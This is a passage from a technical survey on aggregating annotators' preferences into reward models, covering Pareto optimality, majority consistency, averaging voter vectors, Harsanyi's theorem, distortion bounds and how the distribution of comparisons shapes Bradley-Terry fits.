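- Two hinges divide the plane into at most four regions, so at least three of the twelve candidates in a strip share a region. Three points that are not on a line determine a flat surface, so the network has the target's gradient there. This gives −(1, 1) in the first strip and −M(1, 1) in the second.
- If the two units contribute gradients u and v when active, the network's only possible non-zero gradients are u, v and u + v. Two of these have to equal −(1, 1) and −M(1, 1), so u and v are both multiples of (1, 1). Both hinges are therefore lines of the form x + y = constant, parallel to each other.
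- One hinge has to lie between the strips, where the slope changes. The other cannot bend the surface between the first strip and the origin, because the target's values at both ends already lie on a single slope.

The near-copy and its original lie in that last stretch, where every optimal network equals −x − y plus a constant. Moving the near-copy by ε(1, 2) makes it better for all three voters but lowers its reward by about 3ε. For wider networks, the proof rules out a finite set of values for M that might let the hinges take other directions. The number of candidates grows in proportion to d³.

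The bound on the parameters is partly technical. The loss is convex in a polynomial's coefficients, so a minimum inside a bounded region is also a global minimum. This doesn't hold for a network's parameters, and the proof uses the bound to ensure that an optimum exists and changes little when the near-copy moves. Any larger bound also works, though the near-copy may have to be closer to its original.

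### A larger model can fit any given dataset

In both theorems, the developer fixes the degree or width before the candidates that cause the failure are chosen. The theorems therefore do not provide one dataset on which every polynomial or every network fails. For the logistic loss, no such finite dataset exists if every voter ranks every candidate and voters disagree enough for a finite optimum. A polynomial of high enough degree, or a wide enough network with large enough parameters, can give any rewards to a finite set of distinct candidates. The fit then matches the unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit, which follows Borda and satisfies PO. For the 27 candidates above, 26 hidden units are enough.

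In the four-candidate example, a quadratic can give the candidates any rewards, and the best quadratic under the squared loss puts c₁′ ahead of c₁ by 0.5. But the two candidates are only 0.0014 apart, so the reward has to climb at an average rate of about 350 between them, compared with a slope of about 1.3 for the linear fit. A reward that changes this fast in response to three votes is likely to score new responses near the pair badly, even if it satisfies PO on the training candidates.

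A developer can repair a known failure by enlarging the model, but cannot choose a size in advance that is sure to avoid failure on every future dataset. Measures that stop a large model from memorising noise, such as penalties on large parameters, also limit how steeply its reward function can climb. The theorems don't establish how often this matters with real preference data.

### Deeper networks and transformers

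Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen embedding, and to transformers with a fixed architecture, under the same assumptions about the loss and with suitable parameter bounds. Nobody has proved this. Halpern and colleagues write that the linear failure extends to richer parametric reward classes. This has been proved for polynomials and for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but not for the large models that developers train.

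The conjecture is plausible because any fixed architecture has a limited number of parameters, and enough candidates might exhaust its degrees of freedom. But the existing proof doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on each hidden unit adding a fixed vector to the gradient. In a deeper network, a unit's effect depends on which units in later layers are active, so knowing the gradient in a few regions reveals much less about the hinges.

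The proofs are also difficult to extend to transformers. In the proofs, a candidate can be placed anywhere in the plane, as close to another as needed. A transformer reads text, which is discrete, so a similar construction would require actual texts that can serve as those candidates. If the embedding also changes during training, the candidates' positions are no longer fixed.

It is also unclear whether repairs designed for linear rewards work for non-linear ones. Nasipuri and colleagues add corrections to a linear reward, but leave open whether their method extends to non-linear rewards, such as convex functions of the features.

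### Richer embeddings

The theorems above fix the features and vary the function that turns them into a reward. Dong and colleagues instead allow any function of the embedding and vary how much the embedding can distinguish. They measure a reward's *excess loss*, which is its logistic loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that outputs the exact share of annotators who prefer each response in every pair.

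Let p be the true share for a pair, and let p_φ be the average share over all pairs that look the same after embedding. Write KL(p‖q) for the extra loss from predicting q when the true probability is p:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The excess loss then splits exactly into two averages over pairs of responses:

average of KL(p‖p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ‖σ(r(y) − r(y′))).

The first term is the information the embedding discards. The second is the loss added by fitting the averaged shares p_φ with a single scale of rewards. The split is exact because neither the reward nor p_φ can differ between pairs that the embedding doesn't distinguish, so replacing p with its average p_φ doesn't change the second term.

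The three-voter Condorcet cycle, with the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, shows how loss can move from one term to the other. Each pairwise majority is two-thirds, and the best reward gives all three responses the same score.

| Embedding | Information lost | Cost of a single scale | Total per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three responses look the same | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| a and b look the same | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
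| All three responses look different | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

In the first two rows, the average share on every pair is a half, so the averages don't show the cycle. In the last row the embedding does show the cycle, but no reward can represent it, because the log-odds of the three majorities add up to 3 ln 2, about 2.08, around the cycle, while differences in reward always add up to zero.

Dong and colleagues use this mismatch to derive a general lower bound on the second term. The bound grows with the square of the sum around each cycle. They assume that each richer embedding keeps every distinction the previous one made, and limit how extreme the reward's predictions can be. Under these assumptions, a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles rises as the embedding becomes richer, though the frequency itself need not rise at every step.

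They tested the decomposition on synthetic data and three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and human judgments of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). They embedded the items with pretrained sentence models and fitted one reward to each group of items that shared an embedding. As the embedding dimension increased, the first term fell and the second rose on all three real datasets.

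The two trends support the theory, but they do not explain why the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. If a richer embedding keeps every earlier distinction, every reward that was possible before is still possible, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. The synthetic embeddings keep these distinctions by construction. Any rise in the total must therefore come from limits on the rewards or from an imperfect fit. Dong and colleagues fitted the rewards by gradient descent, which can stop short of the optimum. Their results do not show that a perfectly fitted reward would do better with a coarser embedding.

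Training the embedding together with the reward does not guarantee a good balance either. In a synthetic experiment, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and shifting the responses towards those that scored well. Both the total excess loss and the information lost by the embedding rose over the rounds. Each shift changes which responses the model has to distinguish, and the procedure does not ensure that they become easier to tell apart.

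A coarse embedding can by itself cause a reward model to violate PO. Suppose every voter ranks f ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c, but a and c share one embedding and b and f share another. The group with b and f wins three of the four comparisons between the groups. If the data contain each of these comparisons equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit scores b and f higher than a and c by ln 3, about 1.10, so b scores above a even though every voter prefers a. Any function of the embedding that puts a above b also puts c above f, which reverses another unanimous preference. The problem disappears if the embedding separates all four responses and the reward can be any function of it.

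## Averaging the voters' reward functions

The reversals described so far arise when a developer fits one reward to many voters' comparisons. If the developer knew each voter's parameter vector, a simpler method would be to add the vectors up. Write v_i for voter i's vector, and choose weights w_i ≥ 0 that are not all zero. The combined vector is

θ = w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n,

and a candidate's reward is the same weighted sum of the rewards the voters give it. Dividing by the total weight turns the sum into an average and leaves the ranking unchanged. The 2017 system for autonomous vehicles combined its voters in this way, with equal weights.

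### Which axioms averaging satisfies

Averaging takes vectors as input, so it is not a linear rank aggregation rule in the sense used so far. We can still apply the axioms to the rankings that the vectors produce.

A weighted sum of linear rewards is linear, so the output ranking is feasible unless some candidates tie. Averaging satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. When every voter prefers a to b, each ⟨v_i, x_a − x_b⟩ is positive, so their weighted sum is positive too.

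Separability holds when every voter has the same weight. The vector for two groups combined is the sum of their separate vectors, so if both groups' vectors rank a above b, the combined vector does too. The Bradley-Terry fit can violate this stronger, pairwise form of the axiom when comparison counts differ.

Averaging can override a majority. Suppose two voters have the vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), so the sum is (2, 1). Under this sum, candidate a = (1, 0) scores 2 and candidate b = (0.8, 0.6) scores 2.2. Averaging therefore ranks b above a, although two of the three voters prefer a.

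| Candidate | Each voter at (1, 0) | Voter at (0, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Two of the three voters rank a first, and their ranking is feasible, but the sum ranks b first. This violates both PMC and majority consistency. The sum is higher for b because the third voter gains 0.6 from it, while the other two lose only 0.2 each.

Some people would count this in favour of averaging. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether PMC is desirable when it applies to every direction in feature space. Suppose a share p of the voters have one vector and the rest have another. PMC then requires the larger group's direction, so raising p from 49% to 51% replaces the second group's reward with the first's, whereas the average moves only slightly.

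Averaging also avoids the conclusion of Arrow's theorem. The order of a and b depends only on the voters' reward gaps between those two candidates, and no voter is a dictator when the weights are equal. Arrow's theorem does not rule this out because it applies to rules that use only rankings, and averaging uses the size of the gaps.

### Respecting unanimity in every direction

Averaging is essentially the only way to respect unanimity on every possible comparison. The version of PO that Hollender and Kraiczy propose for unseen comparisons requires the output θ to satisfy ⟨θ, x⟩ > 0 whenever a direction x satisfies ⟨v_i, x⟩ > 0 for every voter i.

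Suppose there is a direction x₀ that every voter favours. Then θ meets the requirement exactly when it is non-zero and equals a sum Σ w_i v_i with every w_i ≥ 0. The set of all such sums is the cone generated by the voters' vectors.

The argument for PO above shows that every non-zero vector in the cone meets the requirement. The converse uses Farkas's lemma, a close relative of Gordan's theorem. For any θ, exactly one of these is true:

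- θ = Σ w_i v_i for some weights w_i ≥ 0.
- Some y satisfies ⟨v_i, y⟩ ≥ 0 for every voter, and ⟨θ, y⟩ < 0.

If θ lies outside the cone, the lemma therefore supplies a direction y that no voter opposes and along which the reward falls. Some voters may be indifferent to y, so y alone does not prove a violation. Adding a small multiple of x₀ fixes this. For x = y + εx₀,

⟨v_i, x⟩ ≥ ε⟨v_i, x₀⟩ > 0 for every voter,

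while ⟨θ, x⟩ stays negative if ε is small enough. All the voters favour x and the reward falls along it, so θ violates the requirement. The zero vector fails as well, because it gives no increase along x₀.

Without the condition that x₀ exists, θ can respect unanimity and still lie outside the cone. For example, two voters with the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) agree on no direction, so every θ respects unanimity.

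In the four-candidate example, where the logistic fit reversed a unanimous preference, the voters' vectors were (1, 4) and (−1, 0) and the fitted vector was about (0.337, 0.195). Only one pair of weights produces this vector:

(0.337, 0.195) ≈ 0.049 · (1, 4) − 0.288 · (−1, 0).

The second weight is negative, so the fit lies outside the cone, as if the developer had counted the minority voter's preferences in reverse. The plain sum of the three voters' vectors, (1, 8), ranks c′ (reward 0.03) above c (reward 0), as all three voters do.

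Requiring the aggregate reward vector to lie in the cone generated by the voters' vectors is stricter than requiring Pareto optimality (PO) on a finite list of candidates. A vector outside the cone can still rank every unanimous pair on the list correctly if none of those pairs differs in a direction where the vector contradicts the voters. No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee the stricter requirement. If all the voters share one vector v, the cone contains only multiples of v, so the rule would have to return the exact direction of v. But a ranking of finitely many candidates only narrows v down to a cell, the set of vectors that produce that ranking.

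### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists know a closely related result as Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns preferences over lotteries and has three premises:

- Each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

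The theorem concludes that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

Linear rewards fit this framework because a lottery's expected reward is the reward of its average feature vector. For example, a lottery with a 30% chance of a and a 70% chance of b has an expected reward of ⟨θ, 0.3x_a + 0.7x_b⟩. Under the third premise, θ gives two lotteries the same expected reward whenever all the voters are indifferent between them, so θ is a linear combination of the voters' vectors.

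Those multiples can be negative. In the four-candidate example, no non-zero difference leaves both kinds of voter indifferent, so the third premise rules nothing out, not even the faulty fit. Ensuring non-negative weights requires a further premise, that society prefers one lottery to another whenever every individual does. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Harsanyi to justify using non-negative weighted sums but mention only the premise about indifference.

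The standard objection is that people's choices alone do not determine how to compare their utilities. If a utility function u describes someone's choices among lotteries, 10u describes them equally well. Multiplying a person's utility by 10 and dividing their weight by 10 leaves the sum unchanged, so the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but not which of them, if any, are equal. Choosing the weights requires judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. Harsanyi thought people can make such judgments by imagining themselves in someone else's position. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the related objection that a utility function built from choices under risk may not measure well-being, in which case a weighted sum of such functions is not a sum of people's welfare.

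The objection is weaker if the voters are written principles. The weights then reflect how much the developer cares about helpfulness compared with honesty, and choosing them does not require comparing people's experiences.

### Rankings do not reveal the scale

The same difficulty prevents a developer from computing the average from rankings. In the five-voter profile, three voters have the vector (2, 1) and two have (−1, 1), and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0). Multiplying one dissenter's vector by a positive number k changes none of the five rankings, but it changes the sum:

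| k | Sum of the vectors | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (4.9, 4.1) | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| 1 | (4, 5) | b ≻ a ≻ c |
| 10 | (−5, 14) | b ≻ c ≻ a |

One voter's scale is therefore enough to produce all three of the rankings that PO allows for this profile.

Winner monotonicity can fail for the same reason. With these candidates, the voter vectors (−1, −5) and (3, 4) sum to (2, −1), which ranks a first. Suppose the first voter, who ranked c ≻ a ≻ b, moves a to the top, and the new vector is (0.5, −0.1). Candidate a has risen in one ranking and fallen in none, but the sum is now (3.5, 3.9), which ranks b first. This happens because the first voter's new vector penalizes b much less than the old one did.

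One response is to scale every voter's vector to length 1. This removes the arbitrary scale but leaves the direction uncertain. The ranking a ≻ b ≻ c is consistent with any direction strictly between (1, 0) and (1, 1), and b ≻ c ≻ a with any direction strictly between (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If the three majority voters are close to (1, 0) and the two dissenters close to (0, 1), the sum is near (3, 2) and a wins. If they are close to (0.71, 0.71) and (−1, 0), the sum is near (0.12, 2.12) and b wins. Asking voters to rank lotteries over the candidates could eventually determine each vector's direction but never its length, because a voter with the vector 10v makes the same choices as one with v.

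Setting all lengths to 1 is not neutral either, because the outcome then depends on the units of the features. In the example with voters (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose we measure the second feature in units ten times as large, so that b becomes (0.8, 0.06). Each voter still cares about the same feature and has a vector of length 1. But the summed rewards are now 2 for a and 1.66 for b, so a wins, although neither the responses nor anyone's preferences have changed.

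### One comparison per voter

If every voter's vector has length 1, a developer can recover the average from only one comparison per voter. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a developer who can choose the comparisons and draw on a large population.

Each voter compares two responses whose features differ in a random direction q, drawn uniformly from all directions. A voter with vector v says yes to q if ⟨v, q⟩ ≥ 0. The directions that this voter accepts form a half-sphere centred on v. By symmetry, their average points along v, so

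average of (q if the voter says yes, otherwise 0) = c_d · v,

where c_d is a known constant that depends only on the number of features d. It is 1/π for two features and about 1/√(2πd) for many. Averaging both sides over the population gives c_d times the average voter. The developer therefore adds up the directions that voters accepted and divides by c_d and the number of voters.

For example, in a population with two-thirds of its voters at (1, 0) and one-third at (0, 1), everyone accepts directions that increase both features, and nobody accepts those that decrease both. Two-thirds accept an increase in the first feature at the expense of the second, and one-third accept the reverse. Averaging all directions, each weighted by the share of voters who accept it, gives (0.212, 0.106). Dividing by 1/π gives (2/3, 1/3), the true average of the voters' reward vectors.

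Estimating the average vector to within ε takes a number of voters proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of features. With 768 features and ε = 0.1, this ratio is 76,800, which must still be multiplied by a constant and a factor for the desired confidence. The paper uses the estimate to choose one response to a prompt, but the estimate is a parameter vector, so it also gives a linear ranking of all the candidates. With finitely many voters, the estimate can fall slightly outside the cone and reverse a unanimous preference if that preference is small.

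The method needs pairs of responses that differ in whatever direction the developer chooses. Ge, Halpern and colleagues assume that such pairs exist and treat producing them as an engineering problem. Ordinary preference data do not cover all directions evenly. If they did, and all differences had the same length, the Bradley-Terry fit would point in the same direction as this average.

### Why inequality requires more information

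The average does not show how unequally a response affects the voters. Suppose half of a population has vectors close to v and the other half has vectors close to −v. The average is zero, so all responses have the same average reward. But a response along v pleases half the voters and displeases the rest, while one perpendicular to v leaves almost everyone indifferent. Every comparison splits the population evenly, whatever v is, so a developer who wants to avoid the divisive response cannot identify it from single comparisons.

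Asking each voter two questions can distinguish populations that one question per voter cannot. Suppose each voter is asked whether they accept (1, 1) and whether they accept (1, −1). If the population is split evenly between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each voter gives the same answer to both questions. If it is split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1), each voter gives opposite answers. In both populations, half the voters say yes to each question, so the populations can be distinguished only by matching each voter's two answers. Preference datasets usually omit annotator identifiers, which makes this matching impossible.

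Two comparisons per voter determine the entire distribution of voters' vectors, although estimating its finer details may take far more voters. One comparison per voter is also enough if voters report whether their preference is strong, and this holds for almost any threshold for "strong". It assumes that the same threshold applies to everyone, which again means comparing strength of preference between people.

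With this information, a developer can maximise risk-adjusted welfare, defined as the average reward minus α times the standard deviation of the voters' rewards. Maximising this objective selects one candidate but does not generally give a linear ranking, because the standard deviation is not linear in the features. It can also violate PO when α is large, meaning that aversion to inequality is strong. Suppose the voters are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let a = (1, 3) and b = (0.9, 0.9), ignoring the length of the candidates' vectors. Both voters prefer a, whose rewards average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. With α = 2, however, a scores 0 and b scores 0.9, so b is selected.

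### How much welfare rankings can guarantee

Often a developer has only rankings and cannot choose which questions to ask. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, by Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), measures how much total utility a rule can lose in that situation. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility of any candidate to the total utility of the rule's choice. A distortion of 1 means the rule always chooses a candidate with the highest total utility.

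Without limits on scale, the ratio is unbounded, because one voter could have an enormous utility for a candidate whom everyone else ranks last. The paper therefore assumes that all voter and candidate vectors have non-negative entries that sum to 1. It also assumes that each voter's vector is a non-negative combination of the candidates' vectors. The bounds then depend on the number of features, not on the number of candidates or voters.

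A deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of order d³, and none can do better than order d². The rule that achieves d³ chooses a finalist for each feature, the candidate with the most of it, and each voter then votes for their favourite finalist. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the finalist for that feature has an entry of at least 1/d, so each voter's favourite finalist is worth at least 1/d² to them. There are at most d finalists, so the winner gets at least n/d votes and a total utility of at least n/d³. No candidate can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most d³.

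A randomized rule can reduce the distortion to order √d, which is the best possible. Half the time, the rule draws a candidate from a lottery that gives every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d. Otherwise, it draws a committee of about √d candidates and picks a member at random. It draws the committee so that, for any outside candidate, the expected number of the n voters who prefer that candidate to every committee member is at most n/√d. Few voters can therefore lose much by being limited to the committee, and the lottery offsets the remaining loss. The rule's expected total utility is at least 1/(2√d) of the maximum.

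With 768 features, this guarantees only about 1/55 of the best total, which is weak assurance for a reward model. Worst cases may be rare, however. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik also compute the best choice for a particular set of rankings. The rankings confine each voter's vector to a cell, and therefore the average voter to a region. Linear programming then finds the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss over that region. On film ratings and a survey about abortion, this loss fell as the number of features rose, whereas the theoretical bounds worsen with more features. All of these rules choose a single candidate rather than return a linear ranking.

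### What a pooled fit gives each voter

Wojtowicz and colleagues compare the average with the usual Bradley-Terry fit to everyone's pooled labels. Both methods return a parameter vector and therefore a linear ranking. In their model, the deployed system chooses between two responses with the probabilities that its fitted reward implies. They measure a voter's welfare as the expected gain in that voter's reward over choosing by coin toss. Total welfare is highest when the system always chooses the response with the higher average reward.

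If training and deployment involve the same mix of questions, the pooled fit gives each voter the same expected welfare as picking, for each question, a random person who labelled it and following that person's choice. This is because fitting the model sets the derivative of the logistic loss to zero, so the predicted choices and the labels have the same average once each is multiplied by its feature difference. A linear voter's welfare depends only on that average.

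Following a randomly drawn voter's choice ignores how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another. Suppose the only comparison is between the earlier candidates a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6). If the two voters at (1, 0) always choose a and the voter at (0, 1) always chooses b, the pooled fit chooses b a third of the time. This is worse than tossing a coin, because b is worth 0.2 more in total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that drawing voters at random can yield an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare when a minority's strong preference opposes a majority's weak one.

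Noise in the labels changes this. If each voter follows the Bradley-Terry model, the two majority voters choose a only 55% of the time, because their preference is weak, and the third voter chooses b 65% of the time. b then receives 51.5% of the labels, so the pooled fit now slightly favours it. How consistently people answer therefore indicates how strong their preferences are, provided that weak preference is the only cause of inconsistency, since a careless annotator with strong views would look almost indifferent.

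Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the pooled fit as unanimous in the limit of noise-free labels. This is consistent with the fit's failures of PO, because their unanimity condition applies only when all voters have identical preferences. In the four-candidate example, the fit slightly favours the response that everyone likes less, but the voters' gains and losses on the other pairs offset this, so each voter's overall welfare matches that of the random procedure.

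Averaging can also leave some people badly off. Using 2,387 annotators' preferences over chatbot responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that some annotators fared worse than with a coin toss, whether the system used the average, the pooled fit or a randomly selected person. They then maximised average welfare subject to a minimum for every annotator. The solution also maximises a weighted sum of the voters' rewards, with non-negative weights and extra weight for the people whom the minimum protects. The system may, however, have to choose at random between responses that tie under these weights.

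## How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Adding up the voters' parameter vectors always respects unanimity, but preference data contain comparisons rather than these vectors. If the comparisons cover feature space evenly enough, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit points in the same direction as the sum of the voters' vectors, each scaled to length 1. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore ask whether developers could restore the axioms by changing the data and keeping the usual training method.

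### Comparisons as directions and lengths

A linear voter's choice between a and b depends only on the direction of the difference vector x = x_a − x_b, but the length of x also affects the fit, because a longer x in the same direction gives a larger reward gap ⟨θ, x⟩ in the loss.

PO over directions, the version of PO for unseen comparisons, requires the reward to rise in every direction that all voters favour. PMC over directions requires the reward to rise in every direction that a strict majority favours, whenever some θ makes it rise in all of those directions.

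A voter who favours two directions also favours any mixture of them with positive weights. A few comparisons therefore determine a voter's preference over a cone of directions.

### Even coverage restores Pareto optimality

Hollender and Kraiczy prove in their Theorem 4 that a loss-based linear fit satisfies PO over directions if every direction is equally common in the data, every difference vector has length 1, and every voter judges every comparison. The theorem also requires at least two voters with different directions, and a loss ℓ that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with ℓ′(0) > 0. The logistic and exponential losses meet these conditions on ℓ.

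The proof begins with a single voter. For a θ of fixed length, the voter's total loss depends only on the angle between θ and v_i, because the data are distributed the same way in every direction. A smaller angle gives a lower loss. The directions that the voter favours form a half-sphere, and rotating v_i towards a fixed θ removes a wedge of directions along which the reward falls and adds the opposite wedge, along which the reward rises by the same amounts. Each loss ℓ(t) in the wedge therefore becomes ℓ(−t), which is smaller for every t > 0.

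Now suppose that θ violates PO, so that the reward falls along some unit vector x that every voter favours. Hollender and Kraiczy rotate θ towards x until it is closer to every voter. A reflection does the same in one step:

θ′ = θ − 2⟨θ, x⟩x.

This vector has the same length as θ. Since ⟨θ, x⟩ is negative, θ′ equals θ plus a positive multiple of x, so its inner product with every v_i is larger. Every voter's loss is therefore lower at θ′, and θ was not optimal. (If the reward is merely constant along x, a small change to x makes it fall, unless θ = 0. The zero vector isn't optimal either, because a small step along x lowers the loss.)

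### The logistic case

For the logistic loss we can find the direction of the fit exactly. Let s be the reward lead of the candidate that the voter chose. Then

ln(1 + e^(−s)) = −s/2 + ln(e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2)).

The last term is even, meaning it has the same value at s and −s, so it doesn't depend on which candidate the voter chose. The voters' choices therefore affect the loss only through −s/2.

Write u_i for voter i's vector scaled to length 1. If each difference vector points towards the candidate that voter i chose, the average of these vectors is k_d u_i, where k_d is a positive constant that depends only on the number of features. It is 2/π for two features. Averaging over comparisons and adding over n voters gives

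L(θ) = −(k_d/2) · ⟨θ, u₁ + … + u_n⟩ + n · G(|θ|).

The function G averages the even terms, and by symmetry it depends only on the length of θ. So among vectors of any given length, the loss is lowest for the one pointing along u₁ + … + u_n. This sum has positive weights on all the voters' vectors, so it lies in their cone and PO follows.

The formula also shows why at least two voters must differ for a finite optimum to exist. When θ is long and points along the sum u₁ + … + u_n, the loss grows with the length of θ at a rate proportional to n − |u₁ + … + u_n|. If all the voters share one direction, this difference is zero and the loss instead keeps falling as θ grows, so there is no finite optimum.

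The same calculation works for the squared loss, since (1 − s)² = −2s + (1 + s²). Theorem 4 doesn't cover this loss because it is not nondecreasing, but the loss's optimum also points along the sum.

### Majority consistency still fails

With two voters at (1, 0), one at (0, 1) and even coverage, the logistic fit points along (2, 1). The two voters at (1, 0) form a majority, so PMC requires the reward to rise in every direction that increases the first feature, and only a reward vector that is a positive multiple of (1, 0) does this. For example, two of the three voters prefer a response with 1 more of the first feature and 3 less of the second than another, but the fit scores it lower, because 2 · 1 − 1 · 3 = −1. The fitted reward falls in about 15% of the directions that the majority favours.

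Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 5 extends this to every strictly convex, nondecreasing loss that is bounded below and differentiable with ℓ′(0) > 0. Let a share p of the voters be at (0, 1) and the rest at (1, 0). When p is exactly one half, the optimum points along (1, 1) by symmetry. The optimum changes continuously with p, so it is still close to that diagonal when p is slightly below one half, although PMC already requires (1, 0) there.

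### Unequal lengths

The lengths can vary without affecting PO if they are independent of direction and of the voter. If they depend on direction, PO can fail even when all directions are equally common. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this in Proposition 1. Their proof uses two almost opposite voters with almost equal weights, and the lengths follow an ellipse.

In an example with five voters, three are at 45° and two at 224°, measured from the axis of the first feature. They all favour the directions between 134° and 135° and disagree about nearly all others. The comparison lengths follow an ellipse, from 1 along the first feature to 2 along the second. The logistic fit then points at about 40°. A fit respects the voters' agreement only if its angle is between 45° and 224°, so this fit reverses every preference they share. If all the lengths were equal, the fit would point at 47°, which is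 within that range.

Dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss leaves the voters' preferences unchanged, but it can correct the ranking of one pair and make the ranking of another contradict the majority. In the earlier four-candidate example, the fit put c above c′ although all three voters prefer c′. After normalisation, the fitted vector is about (−0.40, 2.03), and c′ scores 0.014 more than c. However, the fit now ranks b above a, although two of the three voters prefer a.

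In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that the distance between two responses' embeddings also affects training in real reward models. Among pairs with about the same prediction error, those whose embeddings were further apart produced larger training updates. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the pairs that test reasoning had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. A correct solution and one with a single fatal mistake can have nearly identical embeddings.

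Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the distance between the two embeddings. It improved accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. But weighting the loss is different from normalising the difference vector, because the reward gap inside the logistic function still grows with distance. On the five voters above, only normalising the vector restores PO:

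| Treatment of the comparisons | Angle of the fit | Unanimous preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 40° | reversed |
| Loss divided by length, as in NormBT | 37° to 38° | reversed |
| Difference vector divided by length | 47° | respected |

Xie and colleagues designed NormBT to improve accuracy, not to satisfy PO, so this is no criticism of their results.

Normalising can also do harm. PO doesn't depend on the units of the features, so the guarantee for even coverage also holds for any data that a linear change of features would make even. This includes any Gaussian cloud of difference vectors, however stretched. Suppose such a cloud is twice as wide along the second feature as along the first, with three voters at 45° and two at 226°. The fit to the raw differences points at 43° and matches the voters' preferences wherever they all agree. Dividing every difference by its length leaves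 the directions bunched around the second axis, so the fit moves to about 49° and reverses every preference the voters share. A developer could avoid this by rescaling the features so that the differences spread equally in all directions before normalising.

Normalising also doesn't help with directions that are rare in the data. In the earlier example, ten prompts have disputed responses like a, b and c, and one more prompt has a unanimous pair that differs by (−0.5, 0.25). If the ten prompts are increased to a hundred, the logistic fit scores the response that all three voters prefer 0.24 below the other, even with every difference scaled to length 1.

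For such cases Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving some comparisons more weight or, at worst, collecting new ones. To detect the imbalance, they suggest principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They don't derive how many comparisons would be enough. With hundreds of features the number could be large, and real pairs of responses may not exist for every direction.

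The paper's claims have become narrower. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version states that uniform data "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees" for broad classes of losses, and calls this a recipe for alignment with provable guarantees. The revised version claims only PO, and only for linear rewards with equal lengths as well as uniform directions. It presents dataset design as an approach motivated by the results. The narrower wording is the accurate one, given Theorem 5 and Proposition 1.

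### Should a reward model follow the majority?

Failing PMC matters less if PMC is a bad requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy object to it because the output jumps when the majority switches from one group to the other. With voters at (1, 0) and (0, 1), raising one group's share from 49% to 51% turns the reward by 90° under PMC and reverses the preference along half of all directions. The same change turns the logistic fit with even coverage by only 2.3°.

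*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) makes a similar argument about combining criteria. A traveller might want hotels sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location. The Kemeny rule returns the price ranking and ignores the other two criteria. The squared Kemeny rule, which minimises the squared number of disagreements, comes closer to an average. If two rankings weighted 70% and 30% disagree on ten pairs, its output matches the first on seven and the second on three. The same reasoning applies to a reward model whose voters are weighted principles.

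With only two candidates, any rule that ranks the one with more support first must switch its ranking abruptly when support crosses 50%. Strong optimisation of the reward can then turn this switch into a complete change in what the language model writes. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to this last step in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They propose that the probability of each response should be at least roughly proportional to the share of people who rank it first. This requirement applies to the language model's outputs, so a reward model that only ranks responses cannot meet it alone.

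The case for majority rule is strongest when annotators disagree because some of them are mistaken. If three annotators independently judge a factual question and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, and with 101 annotators this rises to about 98%. Lederer and colleagues accept that majoritarian behaviour is desirable in such settings and in elections.

Fairness is also an argument for following the majority. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds to added support. Any other rule for two options must give up one of these properties, perhaps for a good reason, such as taking account of how strongly a minority prefers one option. PMC also limits manipulation. If more than half of the voters submit the same feasible ranking, the others cannot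 change the result, whereas every voter's report affects an average.

These arguments support PMC for human annotators on questions with a right answer, and perhaps for groups who have agreed to settle their differences by vote. They give little reason to apply PMC to weighted principles. There is no comparable justification for violating PO, either with human annotators or with weighted principles.

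### Near-duplicate responses

Near-duplicates also change which comparisons the data contain, because each paraphrase of an answer adds another set of comparisons with the other responses.

In the five-voter profile, the Bradley-Terry fit puts b first, with 7 Borda points to a's 6. Suppose the data also include three exact copies of b, and annotators split evenly when they compare one copy with another. Candidate a gains 3 points from each copy, since three of the five voters prefer a to b, but b gains only 2.5. The totals become 15 for a and 14.5 for b, so adding copies of b moves a into first place even though no voter's opinion has changed.

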